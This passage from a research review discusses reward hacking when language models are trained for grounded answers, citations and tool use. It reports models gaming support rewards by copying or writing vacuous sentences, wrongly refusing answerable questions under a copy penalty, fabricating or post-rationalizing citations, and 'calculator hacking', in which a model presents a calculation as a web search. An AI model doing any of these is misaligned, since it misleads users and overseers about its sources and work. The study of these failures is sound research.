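| GRPO, KL penalty | 92.3 | 41.8% | 39.2% | 14.7% | 28.5% | 60.0 |
| GRPO, copy penalty | 92.0 | 20.2% | 11.8% | 64.5% | 67.4% | 36.9 |

Plain GRPO brought the reward close to its maximum and made the answers much worse. By the end, 81.0% of them contained no sentence the model had written itself. Copying can't explain the whole increase in reward, since at the rates given earlier a fully copied answer would average only 95.8. The answers had also shrunk to less than a fifth of their original length, presumably because the model kept only what was safest to copy.

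The same training had a different effect on Llama-3.1-8B. Its copying fell from 45.5% to 4.6%, and its most frequent sentences became "A film was made." and "A song was released." The reward reached 99.8 while exact match fell from 35.2% to 0.5%. These sentences are self-written and supported, but anyone who asks about a film already knows that someone made it. Such sentences often made up the whole answer rather than just padding it. Pham and colleagues call a sentence *vacuous* if the checker accepts it when given only the question instead of the passages, and the table reports the vacuous share of supported self-written sentences.

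A common way to limit reward hacking is a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the original model. With this penalty, copying stayed near its original level, but answers became shorter and emptier and refusals more than doubled. In theory, the best a model can do under the penalty is to give each answer $y$ a probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

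where $\pi_0(y)$ is the answer's original probability and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. At any strength, training favors answers with higher rewards, however they earned them. A stronger penalty weakens the shortcuts, but it weakens real improvement too.

The copy penalty subtracts an amount proportional to the share of copied words. Pham and colleagues set its size to the gap $s_c - s_a$, measured on the training questions, so that copying a sentence would earn no more than writing one. Copying fell to 11.8%, but the model refused 64.5% of the questions. The reward was still 92.0, which is possible only if the checker accepted most refusals as supported statements about the passages.

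Many of these refusals were wrong. Across all the models and question sets in the study, a language-model judge found that the passages at least partly answered 47.2% of the questions refused under the copy penalty. One question asked for the tax rate on lottery winnings in California, and the passage stated that California does not tax winnings from its own lottery. Two versions of Qwen3.5-4B, one trained with each penalty, replied that the passages did not contain the answer.

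Pham and colleagues also tried DPO, a method that learns from pairs of finished answers instead of from a running reward. In each pair, the preferred answer had the higher share of supported sentences. Copying rose to 53.4%, and it still rose to 44.9% when the two answers in each pair copied about equally.

### Authored-Sentence Credit

Part of the problem is that GRPO gives every sentence the same advantage as its answer. Among sentences with a nonzero advantage in samples from the untrained models, GRPO would have reinforced 72.0% of the copied ones and 75.5% of the self-written ones that were supported and not vacuous. The advantage therefore hardly distinguishes the two kinds.

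The method that Pham and colleagues propose, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), changes both the reward and the comparison. A sentence earns credit only if it passes three tests:

- it is not copied;
- the question alone does not support it;
- the passages do support it.

A sentence that passes gets credit that rises with $p$, the checker's probability that the sentence is supported. The credit is $1 - \ln p / \ln 0.5$, which is 0 when $p$ is 0.5, about 0.85 at 0.9, and 1 at 1. A sentence that fails any test gets 0.

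ASC then computes advantages with GRPO's formula, but compares each sentence's credit with those of all sentences in all sampled answers to the same question.

Take two answers of three sentences each. The first has two good self-written sentences and one copied sentence, all supported, so its support reward is 1. The second has two good self-written sentences and one unsupported sentence, so its reward is 2/3. If the good sentences all get full credit, the advantages are:

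| Sentence | GRPO | ASC |
|---|---|---|
| First answer: two good sentences | +1.00 each | +0.71 each |
| First answer: copied sentence | +1.00 | −1.41 |
| Second answer: two good sentences | −1.00 each | +0.71 each |
| Second answer: unsupported sentence | −1.00 | −1.41 |

GRPO reinforces the copied sentence and discourages two good sentences because of the answers they appear in. ASC corrects both mistakes, but it penalizes an accurate quotation as much as a fabrication.

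That choice is debatable. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) instead trains models to copy more from the passages, on the grounds that answers with more copying contain fewer unsupported claims. It reports that training on only 365 examples improved results by 12.2% to 24.5% on FaithEval, which tests whether models stick to the text they are given. Copying may be the right behavior when a lawyer needs the exact wording of a contract, and Pham and colleagues accept that the plain support reward already suits such applications.

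### Fewer errors, but not clearly better answers

The main experiments tested four models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on five sets of questions, for a total of 20 combinations. Three of the question sets were not used in training. Gemma-4-31B, which is from a different model family and was also not used in training, judged whether the passages supported each self-written sentence.

ASC lowered the error rate in self-written sentences by a median of 38%. The rival rewards lowered it by 31% to 36%, but in 55 of their 60 results the model also copied more, refused more, wrote emptier sentences or gave much shorter answers. Models trained with ASC did none of these in any of the 20 combinations. They also wrote a median of 46% more supported self-written sentences per answer, according to a second checker that had no role in training. In all 20 combinations, that checker found a larger share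 of self-written sentences supported than in the original model's answers. A third checker found the same in 19.

Two human annotators confirmed the direction of the result but found a smaller effect. For each of 250 questions, they labeled one self-written sentence from the original Llama-3.1-8B and one from its ASC version. They judged 33.2% of the original model's sentences unsupported and 24.8% of the ASC version's, a reduction of about a quarter. For the same model and question set, the figures from Gemma, the automatic judge, were 27.9% and 17.4%, a reduction of 38%. The human sample is small, but Gemma's labels may overstate the gain.

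Training Qwen3.5-9B without ASC's copy test raised the average share of copied words from 22.2% to 33.3%. Removing the vacuity test raised the share of vacuous sentences from 13.3% to 19.1% and doubled the error rate on one of the unseen question sets. Going back to whole-answer advantages raised the error rate on four of the five sets.

A close paraphrase passes the copy test, so a model could learn to get the reward by copying a sentence and changing a few words. This doesn't seem to have happened, since ASC's models wrote fewer near-copies than the original models did in 17 of the 20 combinations.

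ASC's results are weaker when whole answers are judged. Counting ties as half, Gemma preferred ASC's answers to those of the original model 51.0% of the time, and a second judge from another company preferred them 49.1% of the time. Both judges scored every rival reward below 50% against the original model, so ASC at least did not make the answers worse. The human annotators compared 75 pairs and preferred ASC in 22 and the original in 12, with 41 ties.

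The 46% increase in supported sentences is a weak reason to expect the judges to prefer ASC's answers, because the count leaves out copied sentences and a model can raise it by rewording what it used to copy. The share of the reference answers' main points that the responses covered rose only from 45.0% to 46.8%. Readers seem to get slightly more information than before, with fewer errors and more of it in the model's own words.

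ASC also makes models answer too often. The original models sometimes refused because the passages lacked the answer, and ASC's models usually answered anyway. On 181 such questions, the judge preferred ASC's answer only 32.3% of the time.

### From answers to reasoning traces

All of these results concern answers, and Pham and colleagues switched off the Qwen models' separate reasoning mode. The same reward equation would apply to a reasoning trace written with documents at hand. Copying would still raise the score wherever copied sentences are supported more often than sentences the model writes itself.

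Copying can be useful in a trace, though, much as a person might write down the relevant figures before a calculation. Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Copy Less, Ground More*, studied traces on long arithmetic problems in which a program had marked the evidence each answer needed. When DeepSeek-V3.2 answered correctly, it had copied that evidence more and everything else less. Five of the six other models they tested also copied more selectively when they were right.

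They then added a reward for overlap between the trace and the needed evidence to the reward for the correct answer. This lowered average accuracy for all three models they trained. On documents of up to 128,000 tokens, Qwen3.5-9B's average fell from 70.2 with the answer reward alone to 61.9. On one benchmark, a larger model's traces doubled in length, because a model can earn the overlap reward by copying everything. Adding a penalty for copying irrelevant text raised the 9B model's average to 74.8. On shorter documents, using the penalty without the overlap reward also did worse than the answer reward alone (72.0 against 78.5). Selective copying helped, but rewarding it required knowing which evidence was needed.

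A looser reward for quotation can also help. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Context Fidelity via Native Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning*, first taught models to quote the supplied text between special markers in their traces. In reinforcement learning, they then rewarded a trace if everything between the markers appeared in the text, whether or not it was relevant. ASC's copy test would have given those quotations no credit. For Qwen2.5 7B, adding the quotation reward to rewards for accuracy and format raised the average score on five benchmarks from 54.4 to 56.2.

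The timing and weight of a support reward matter too. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, trained a model that alternates between searching and reasoning. Their reward combined answer accuracy with a score for whether the reasoning after each search made proper use of the results. They gave this score a weight of only 0.05 and introduced it gradually after the first pass through the training data:

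| Training | Correct answers | Reasoning that used the results properly |
|---|---|---|
| Answer reward only | 43.1% | 60.8% |
| Both rewards from the start | 43.3% | 76.6% |
| Reasoning reward phased in | 44.7% | 69.7% |

The version with the highest reasoning score was barely more accurate than the one with no reasoning reward. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking and suggest that an early reward limited the model's exploration of other ways to reason. Phasing the reward in improved the reasoning score less but accuracy more, although the accuracy gain was a modest 1.6 points.

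ASC would cause a further problem in traces, because it would also score plans, guesses and inferences that no passage states. "So the competitor caused the fall" and "check whether the customers moved to the competitor" would both get zero credit, which would give them the lowest advantage in the group, the same as an invented sales figure. Reasoning needs such sentences, although an answer made up of factual claims can do without them.

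A sentence can also pass all three tests without contributing anything. On the California lottery question, the ASC version of Qwen3.5-4B correctly answered that the state doesn't tax winnings from its own lottery. It then added that jackpot winners can choose between a single cash payout and an annuity with 30 annual payments. That sentence is self-written, supported by the passage and not implied by the question, but it has nothing to do with the tax rate.

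## Citations that support a claim and citations the model used

Pham and colleagues' checker compared each sentence with all the passages at once. Readers usually want to know which passage to open, so many systems also have the model cite a passage for each claim. A training scheme can then check the citation as well.

Suppose a trace contains "sales fell 12% in 2023 [2]". A program can confirm that document 2 exists, and a person or a language model can read it and judge whether it supports the figure. Neither check shows whether the model got the figure from document 2. The model may have taken it from document 5 or from its training data, then added the "[2]" because document 2 looked like a suitable source.

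It is easiest to check whether a cited source exists, harder to check whether it supports the claim, and hardest to check whether the model used it. A citation that passes a harder check can still fail an easier one. For example, if a model uses a source but misreads it, the citation accurately shows where the claim came from, but the source doesn't support the claim.

### Rewarding references that exist

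Models that answer from memory often invent references. For a student project in a Stanford course, Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to invent fewer of them when answering medical questions. A program looks up each reference in two databases of scholarly publications and accepts it if the title, authors and year match closely enough. If an answer lists $N$ references, of which the program accepts $N_v$ and rejects $N_f$, the reward is

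$$R = \frac{N_v - 2N_f}{N} - 0.1u$$

where $u$ is the share of sentences without a citation. An answer with no references gets −1.

The test used 40 medical questions from a separate dataset, with four answers to each:

| | Before training | After 750 steps |
|---|---|---|
| References per answer | 7.2 | 7.7 |
| Fabricated references | 85.5% | 76.7% |
| Answers with only fabricated references | 39% | 28% |
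| Average reward | −1.56 | −1.31 |

Training with the reward raised the number of real references from 168 to 287 across the 160 answers, and the reward score improved on 30 of the 40 questions. Further training didn't help, and the fabricated share of references crept back up to 79.7%.

Goyal set the reward for citing nothing at −1 to stop the model from avoiding penalties by leaving out references. That penalty is too small for a model this unreliable. If a share $v$ of the references are real, and $u$ is small enough to ignore, the reward is $v - 2(1-v)$, or $3v - 2$, which is above −1 only when more than a third of the references are real. Even the best version of the model would have scored higher by citing nothing. It kept citing, presumably because it almost never wrote an answer without references for GRPO to reinforce.

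Goyal also checked for reward hacking and found no sign that the model was repeating references or reusing the same few across questions. Another check is less convincing because only about three answers had a positive reward before training, and four after. Those answers averaged 2.5 references before training and 7.5 after, which Goyal takes as evidence that the model had stopped scoring well by citing very little.

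The trained model found one way to earn reward without improving its answers. It mentioned the *New England Journal of Medicine* more often, and on one specialized question it shifted towards citing famous papers on other topics. Famous papers are easy to recall correctly, and the checker accepts them even if they are irrelevant to the question. Citing them is a form of padding, like adding true but irrelevant facts.

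### Asking for sources and getting fake ones

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested whether ordinary training already encourages invented references. If the people or programs scoring answers reward citations without checking them, a fake reference scores as well as a real one.

Naboulsi registered the hypotheses and the analysis before running any model. The study covered three families of open models at four stages each. The first stage was a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and the later stages followed successive rounds of post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. All 12 models answered 900 questions about US federal case law, scientific papers and medicine. A third of the questions had a well-known source, a third had an obscure one, and a third had no correct source.

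Each model answered every question under four prompts. One asked the question and nothing more. Another also asked for at least two academic citations. A third said that admitting uncertainty was better than guessing, and a fourth asked for a longer answer without mentioning sources. These are the estimated shares of answers with at least one fabricated citation:

| | Question only | Asked for citations |
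|---|---|---|
| Base models | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| Post-trained models | 34.2% | 73.7% |

Asking for a longer answer raised the post-trained models' rate to only about 45%, so length explains less than half of the increase. Across all 12 models, telling them they could admit uncertainty lowered the share of answers that cited anything to 31.9%, from 67.7% when the prompt was just the question.

The low rates for base models reflect how rarely they cited anything, not honesty. One base model gave citations in only 5.3% of its answers. Naboulsi then added three more models, including a base model that fabricated more when asked for citations (71.7% against 47.8%). Post-trained models in the larger group still showed an increase of about 40 points.

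It is much less clear whether this is reward hacking. Naboulsi predicted that post-training would raise fabrication most on questions with obscure sources, where a model is unlikely to remember the source but an invented one looks just as good. The rate on those questions rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% at the final stage, but it rose about as much on other questions. The study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size with 12 models, and an 83% chance with 15. The estimate with 15 models was slightly opposite to the prediction.

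The timing doesn't fit well either. Most of the rise had already happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers and receives no reward. (Developers may have favored examples with plenty of citations, which would act as a kind of reward.) A simpler explanation is that post-trained models do what the prompt asks, and a model that has to produce two citations without being able to look anything up will invent some. Naboulsi accepts that the study can't rule this out. Ruling it out would require changing the reward during training and seeing whether fabrication changes with it.

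The study gives stronger evidence about what a careless reward would favor. Naboulsi trained a simple scorer on only the surface features of an answer's citations, such as their number and format. On a family of models excluded from its training, the scorer rated the post-trained answer above the base model's 85.8% of the time. When both answers had the same number of citations, the figure was 51.6%, and nearly all of those pairs were ties, so the scorer relied mostly on the number of citations. A reward for that number would therefore favor the models that fabricated more.

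Checking whether a citation exists is also harder than it sounds. Database lookups alone agreed with Naboulsi's labels on 46% of a sample of 50 citations, partly because the databases don't cover everything. Adding a language model that could search the web raised agreement to 96%. But in a later sample, 8 of 20 citations that the databases had confirmed as real were wrong. When Naboulsi rechecked citations of this kind, the estimated difference between post-trained and base models in their response to the request rose from 33.5 to 47.8 points. The conclusion was the same, but the size of the effect depended heavily on the checker. Goyal's checker accepted no fakes in a test on 47 references, but the test included at most 12 fakes, since the checker accepted 35 of the references.

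### Choosing from documents that exist

A search tool makes it much easier to guarantee that cited documents exist. If a model can cite only documents it has retrieved, a program just has to compare the cited identifiers with the retrieved ones, and evaluation can focus on whether the model picked the right document.

In *ATTRICITE*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to identify the source of a citation removed from a passage in a computer science paper. The model searched an index of the literature and received a reward of 1 if it chose the paper originally cited, and 0 otherwise. Training on 350 passages raised accuracy from 49.4% to 59.8% on 299 passages from later papers.

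This reward would give no credit for citing a famous but irrelevant paper, which fixes the problem with Goyal's reward. But authors often choose one of several suitable sources, and this reward treats all the others as wrong. It also needs a human citation to compare against, which a newly written report doesn't have.

### DR Tulu's citation reward

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, reward support itself. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and the scientific literature and then write a long report with citations. Each citation gives the identifier of a snippet, a short piece of text that one of the model's searches returned. A language model extracts the claims from the report, and the scheme then gives each claim $c$ two scores:

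- *Recall*, $r(c)$, is 1 if the cited snippets fully support the claim, 0.5 if they partly support it and 0 if they don't. If the claim has no citation, a judge decides whether it needs one. The score is 0 if it does and 1 if it doesn't.
- *Precision*, $p(c)$, is 1 if the cited snippets are relevant to the claim and 0 if they aren't. A claim with no citation gets 1.

(These aren't the recall and precision of the earlier sections, which measured whether a trace stated the facts an answer needed.) The usual F1 formula combines the two scores into one for the claim, $f(c)$, which is 0 if both are 0. The citation reward is

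$$R_{\text{cite}} = 0.6\,\bar{f} + 0.4\,q$$

where $\bar{f}$ is the average of $f(c)$ over all claims, and $q$ is the share of cited identifiers that resolve, meaning that they match a snippet the model received. A report with no citations has a $q$ of 0.

Here is how a short report on the sales question might score:

| Claim | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales fell 12% in 2023 (cites the accounts) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
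| A competitor opened in March 2023 and charged less (cites a register that confirms only the opening) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| So the competitor caused the fall (no citation, but needs one) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Every firm has good and bad years (no citation needed) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The average is 0.67. If both identifiers resolve, the reward is 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4, or 0.80. Adding two more platitudes would raise it to 0.87, and deleting the conclusion would raise it to 0.93, so the formula has the same two weaknesses as the share of supported claims. Because $q$ has a weight of 0.4, a report whose citations support none of its claims can also earn 0.4 just for copying identifiers correctly.

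This kind of reward also applies to inferences that a simple lookup would skip, such as the conclusion about the competitor. If the judge thinks an inference needs a source, the model can improve its score by finding a document that makes the same inference, attaching one that partly supports it, or leaving the inference out. A better argument for the conclusion would help only if it persuaded the judge that no citation was needed.

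Shao and colleagues combine this reward with others, and most of the training signal comes from rubrics. A language model adds to the rubrics during training and can penalize bad habits as they appear, such as copying snippets word for word to raise the citation scores. Shao and colleagues also give small rewards for searching and for using the right format.

During this training, citation precision on a benchmark of questions about scientific literature rose from 65.3% to 90.5%, and citation recall rose from 51.6% to 71.6%. It is hard to say how much of this came from the citation reward, because the reward was active for only about a third of the 4,000 training steps. The team switched it off after step 650, when it had stopped improving and was slowing training down, and switched it back on at step 3,350 because citation quality had dropped. The drop suggests that the reward helped citation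 quality and that a model may not keep citing as well once the reward is removed.

It doesn't seem to have done much for the rest of the report. Shao and colleagues took the model at step 650 and trained two copies to step 1,300, one with the citation reward and one without:

| Benchmark | With citation reward | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Health questions (HealthBench) | 42.7 | 44.7 |
| Research questions (ResearchQA) | 71.0 | 71.9 |
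| Scientific literature (ScholarQA) | 86.4 | 86.7 |
| General reports (DeepResearchBench) | 42.1 | 41.4 |
| Average | 60.6 | 61.2 |

If the anchoring argument is right, better-sourced claims should lead to better reports, and there is no sign of that here. But both copies had already trained for 650 steps with the reward, so any benefit may have come earlier, and with one run of each, the differences are too small to mean much. *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the same design for a similar research agent, with a weight of 0.2 for citation quality in the total reward and 0.5 for the rubric.

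### Penalties for citing everything

DR Tulu's precision score does little to prevent a model from citing useless documents. The judge decides whether all the snippets cited for a claim are relevant as one combined text, so one good snippet among ten useless ones could pass. A model that cited every document it had retrieved would then rarely lose points, and it would be more likely to include the document that supports the claim. The high citation precision on the benchmark suggests that DR Tulu didn't learn to do this.

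Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, include an explicit penalty. Their agent searches Wikipedia to answer multi-hop questions and lists the documents that support its answer. The judge receives the correct answer and the facts needed to reach it, and gives two scores. *Coverage* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the necessary evidence the cited documents contain. *Redundancy* is 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 1, depending on how many irrelevant documents the agent cited. The advantage of each response is

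$$A = 2z_{\text{answer}} + 3z_{\text{coverage}} - z_{\text{redundancy}}$$

Each $z$ is the response's score on that measure, normalized within the group as in GRPO. The answer score is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and an adjustable amount for declining to answer.

A small gain in coverage can outweigh the redundancy penalty. Suppose all the responses in a group give the same answer. Half cite no unnecessary documents but miss one they need, giving them a coverage of 0.9 and a redundancy of 0. The other half cite everything, giving them a coverage of 1 and a redundancy of 1. Dividing by the standard deviation turns both differences into the same ±1, however small the gain in coverage. The responses that cite everything get 3 − 1 = +2, and the others get −3 + 1 = −2. In a group like this, the penalty favors the responses with fewer citations only if their coverage is just as good.

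Normalizing the scores separately is meant to stop one from dominating because of its scale. Here it also discards the information that a 0.1 gain in coverage came with many irrelevant citations. Subtracting redundancy from coverage before normalizing would have preserved that information. Zhang and colleagues mainly study when an agent should decline to answer. Their main experiments vary the reward for declining, so those results don't show how well the redundancy penalty works.

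### Citations added after the claim

A citation can exist, support the claim and be the only one attached, yet have played no part in producing the claim. Wallat and colleagues (2025) call this post-rationalization in *Correctness Is Not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*. The model writes the claim first, perhaps from memory, and then looks for a passage to support it. Wallat and colleagues devised a probe to detect this and tried it on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model.

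Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the probe on smaller models with better controls. It works as follows:

1. The model answers a question from five numbered passages and ends every sentence with exactly one citation.
2. A program takes four consecutive words from one of those sentences, choosing the four with the most letters, and adds them to the end of a passage that the sentence didn't cite.
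3. The model answers the same question again, with the altered passage in place of the original.
4. The program finds the sentence in the new answer that best matches the old one, and checks whether it now cites the altered passage.

One question was who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model correctly answered Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, which came from an article about him. Passage 4, a plot summary of an episode of a Batman television series, mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. The program then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of passage 4. The model gave the same answer but now cited passage 4, although passage 1 was still there and still supported the claim.

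A model that had taken its answer from the article would have no obvious reason to switch. The switch suggests that the model chose a citation by looking for similar wording.

### The no-planting control

Models might cite an altered passage for reasons unrelated to the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan therefore measure an *attributable rate*:

$$\text{attributable rate} = P(\text{cites the passage} \mid \text{words planted}) - P(\text{cites the passage} \mid \text{no words planted})$$

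In the main version of the probe, the second term is zero by design. Removing the four words restores the original prompt, and the model always picks its most likely next word, so it would write the original answer again. The program chose the passage because that answer didn't cite it for this claim.

The control matters more in other versions. In one, the program plants the words in a passage that the answer already cites for a different sentence, and counts any citation of that passage anywhere in the new answer. The rate was 100% without the planted words, because the program had picked passages that the answer already cited, and planting the words lowered it to between 79% and 90%. Without the control, those lower figures could be mistaken for severe post-rationalization.

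Khan and Bhuyan also dropped the original probe's filter, which counted only cases where the planted words appeared in the new answer. Those words come from the model's own previous answer, and they reappeared in 60% to 74% of answers even when nobody had planted anything.

### Models trained to give correct answers

The study compares Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three search agents that other teams had trained from it by reinforcement learning: Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search. Training rewarded all three for correct final answers, and R-Search also for steps in its search, but it did not reward any of them for citing the right passage. The table shows the attributable rates on four sets of questions. NQ, QAMPARI and HAGRID use passages from Wikipedia, and RAGTruth uses other web pages.

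| Questions | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

On NQ and HAGRID, about one in seven of the original model's citations moved to the altered passage. The rate on RAGTruth was far lower for every model, so a result from one dataset is weak evidence of how a model behaves in general.

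Training on correct answers made no detectable improvement. The only statistically significant difference was on RAGTruth, where R-Search was 3.0 points higher (worse) than the original model. That result is shaky because it was no longer significant when Khan and Bhuyan planted the words in an unrelated passage, or when they counted citations anywhere in the answer.

The study could reliably detect changes of about 7 points or more. That is half of the original model's rate on NQ, so training that removed a third of the post-rationalized citations could easily have gone unnoticed. The agents also had to work in unfamiliar conditions. They normally run their own searches over several turns, but here they received five fixed passages and couldn't search. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model, perhaps because it would normally have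 searched again. Fixing the passages makes the comparison fair, but it leaves open how the agents cite sources that they found themselves. (Whether an agent's reasoning agrees with its own searches is a separate matter, and Search-R1's doesn't always.)

### What the probe can tell us about use

A citation might move for a reason other than post-rationalization. After the planting, passage 4 does contain the words "Heath Ledger plays the". The model was told to answer only from the passages, so citing passage 4 might be a clumsy attempt to obey. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this possibility but haven't checked by hand how often it applies.

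A citation that stays the same during the probe also doesn't prove that the model used the source. The model might remember who played the Joker, write the answer, and then cite the article about Ledger because it is plainly the best match. Four words at the end of a television summary might not change which article it cites, so it would pass the probe without having used the article. A more direct test would be to edit the article so that it names a different actor. If the model still answered "Heath Ledger" and cited the article, the answer can't have come from there.

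Because the three agents were rewarded for correct answers, their results don't show what a citation reward like DR Tulu's would do. Such a reward might well lower the attributable rate. Even with four extra words, the television summary doesn't include the name of the actor who played the Joker in the film, so a careful judge would mark the citation down. But the rate could fall just because the model had become better at matching claims to passages. A reward for support gives the same score to a well-matched citation whether the model read the passage before writing the claim or searched for it afterwards.

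Khan and Bhuyan propose building the probe into training. For each sampled answer, the program would add a few words to the end of a passage, run the model again and lower the reward if the citation changed. The reward would then depend partly on how the model chooses its citations, which no judge can see by reading the finished answer. But because the probe always adds words at the end, the model could exploit it by learning to ignore the last few words of every passage, while still choosing its citations after writing the answer.

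## Tool calls on which the answer does not depend

In Khan and Bhuyan's experiment, the search agents received passages instead of searching for them. Normally, an agent decides when to search, and every call leaves a record. A program can use this record to confirm that the model called a real tool in the right format and got a response, which makes tool calls easy to reward.

The record of a tool call doesn't show what the model did with the result. Suppose a model investigating a fall in a firm's sales looks up the figures, receives five pages, and then writes "so the competitor caused the fall". The record would be the same whether the model had worked through the pages or had settled on the competitor before searching. Unlike a citation, a tool call isn't attached to a particular sentence that someone could compare with the source, yet readers tend to assume that the reasoning after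 it depends on the result.

### Calculator hacking in ChatGPT

OpenAI found that GPT-5.1, which it released in November 2025, sometimes used its browser tool to do a calculation and then behaved as if it had searched the web. In a hypothetical case, a user asks what share of a town's shops closed last year. The model uses the browser to divide 12 by 100, and its reply reads as though the 12% came from a web page.

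OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) calls this calculator hacking and classes it as reward hacking. Presumably something in training rewarded the model for calling the browser without checking whether it had looked anything up. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) calls the behavior "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". A calculation returns no web pages, so the model has nothing to cite.

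Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behavior that OpenAI measured across four releases. Later models did it less. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports rates of 11.0 per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.2 and 35.2 for GPT-5.4. The paper also tracks a broader category, in which the model misstates what a tool returned or attributes an invented result to one. That rate rose from 65.0 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 to 206.8 for GPT-5.4.

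The team had tried to predict the GPT-5.4 figures by replaying old conversations with the new model. Their forecast for calculator hacking was 1.7 per 100,000, about a twentieth of the actual rate and their least accurate forecast. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the replay system and the real one. So even a developer with full access can badly misjudge how often a model will misuse a tool.

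To find these cases, another model, GPT-5 Thinking, read each response together with its reasoning trace. A user who saw only the reply would have had little basis for identifying such a case, because the model that wrote it really had called the browser.

### Searches and calculations

*Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that search tools are more open to this kind of misuse than tools that run code. When a model runs a program, the output is often the answer itself. If the program prints 44 and the model answers 43, the mismatch is obvious, and a program that crashes leaves an error message. A search returns pages of text, and the model still has to decide which parts matter and what follows from them. A model can also remember the author of a famous novel without searching, but it is unlikely to guess the product of two ten-digit numbers. A correct answer is therefore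 better evidence that the model used its calculator than that it used its search results.

But code can also run without affecting the answer. *AgentHabit* (2026), which classifies how agents behave on everyday tasks, has a category for executed code that only prints text or values the model supplied, or a trivial placeholder. Such a program runs without error, and its output matches the answer because the model wrote the answer into the program.

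Some tools let a model crop part of a picture to look at it more closely, but the model still has to interpret what it sees. *CodeV* (2025) tested whether models use these crops by masking them, replacing them with noise or a different part of the picture, or removing them. For two existing systems, Pixel-Reasoner and DeepEyes, this changed the final answer in only about 1% to 5% of runs. For CodeV's own model, which was trained to use the crops, the figure was 8% to 10%. The models could still see the original picture, so some of them may have based their answers on that instead, which would make the tool call unnecessary.

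A model can also depend on a tool's output without judging it well. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) found that models in the Qwen3-VL family lost much less accuracy when the crop was blank than when it showed a random part of the picture, because they could detect that a blank image was wrong but not that a plausible one was.

The important difference is whether the tool's output is already the answer or the model has to interpret it first, not whether the tool searches or runs code.

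### High rewards without reading the results

Ma and colleagues call the problem *tool-call hacking*. They define it as getting high training rewards for correctly formatted tool calls and correct answers, while the model's reasoning and actions do not causally depend on what the tools return. The usual reward for a search agent is

$$R = \lambda R_{\text{format}} + (1-\lambda) R_{\text{answer}}$$

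where $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two parts. Neither part looks at the search results. If a model already knows who wrote a novel, it can run any well-formed search, ignore the pages, give the author's name and receive full marks.

This does no harm as long as the model's memory is right. But training has reinforced a habit of searching without reading the results, which will cause errors when a user asks about something that has changed since training or that the model misremembers.

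Ma and colleagues looked for tool-call hacking in DeepResearcher, an agent that other researchers had trained on the live web with rewards for format and correct answers. They retrained it with an additional tool as DeepResearcher+, which had a search tool that returns titles, addresses and short snippets, a browser that opens a page and extracts what is relevant, and a tool for looking up facts in a knowledge graph. In ordinary use, DeepResearcher+ had almost stopped opening the pages it found, with 94.6% of its calls going to the search tool and 3.2% to the browser.

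Overusing one tool is only weak evidence of tool-call hacking, since search snippets may be enough to answer many questions. Ma and colleagues also tried replacing the text of a search result with the single word "content". DeepResearcher still wrote that it had found the information and would now check something else, which is much stronger evidence because the result contained no information. They print one example and report that the pattern held across queries, but they don't say how often it occurred.

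### How Proof-of-Use rewards the use of evidence

Proof-of-Use, a training scheme from Ma and colleagues, assigns an identifier to every passage or page that a tool returns. Before the model reasons about the results, it must state, yes or no, whether they were helpful and, if so, list the identifiers of the helpful ones.

The *citation reward* for a step is +1 if the declaration is in the right format, a "yes" comes with at least one identifier and a "no" with none, and every identifier matches something the tool returned. Otherwise it is −1. The scheme averages this reward over all steps after the first. A program can check all three conditions reliably, but a model could meet them by writing "yes" and naming the first result every time.

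The *evidence-sensitive reward* is meant to prevent that. The program picks one step with a valid declaration and changes the evidence:

- If the verdict was yes, it replaces the text of the cited results with snippets on an unrelated topic.
- If the verdict was no, it replaces one result with a passage that a language model has written to look relevant, whether or not it is true.

It then recalculates the probability that the model would write "yes" at that point. If $q$ is the original probability and $q'$ is the probability with the altered evidence, the reward is

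$$R_{\text{sens}} = \begin{cases} q - q' & \text{if the verdict was yes} \\ q' - q & \text{if the verdict was no} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the model finds the firm's accounts and gives "yes" a probability of 0.9. The program swaps the accounts for a page about gardening, and the probability falls to 0.1. The reward is the drop, 0.8. If the probability had been 0.9 with either page, the reward would have been 0.

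The rest of the reward concerns the final answer. An *answer-support* score between 0 and 1 measures how well the cited evidence supports the answer, and a *correctness* score compares the answer with the known one. A language model judges both. The scheme combines them as

$$R_{\text{final answer}} = \alpha R_{\text{support}} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{correct}}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\kappa(\tau - \bar{c})}}$$

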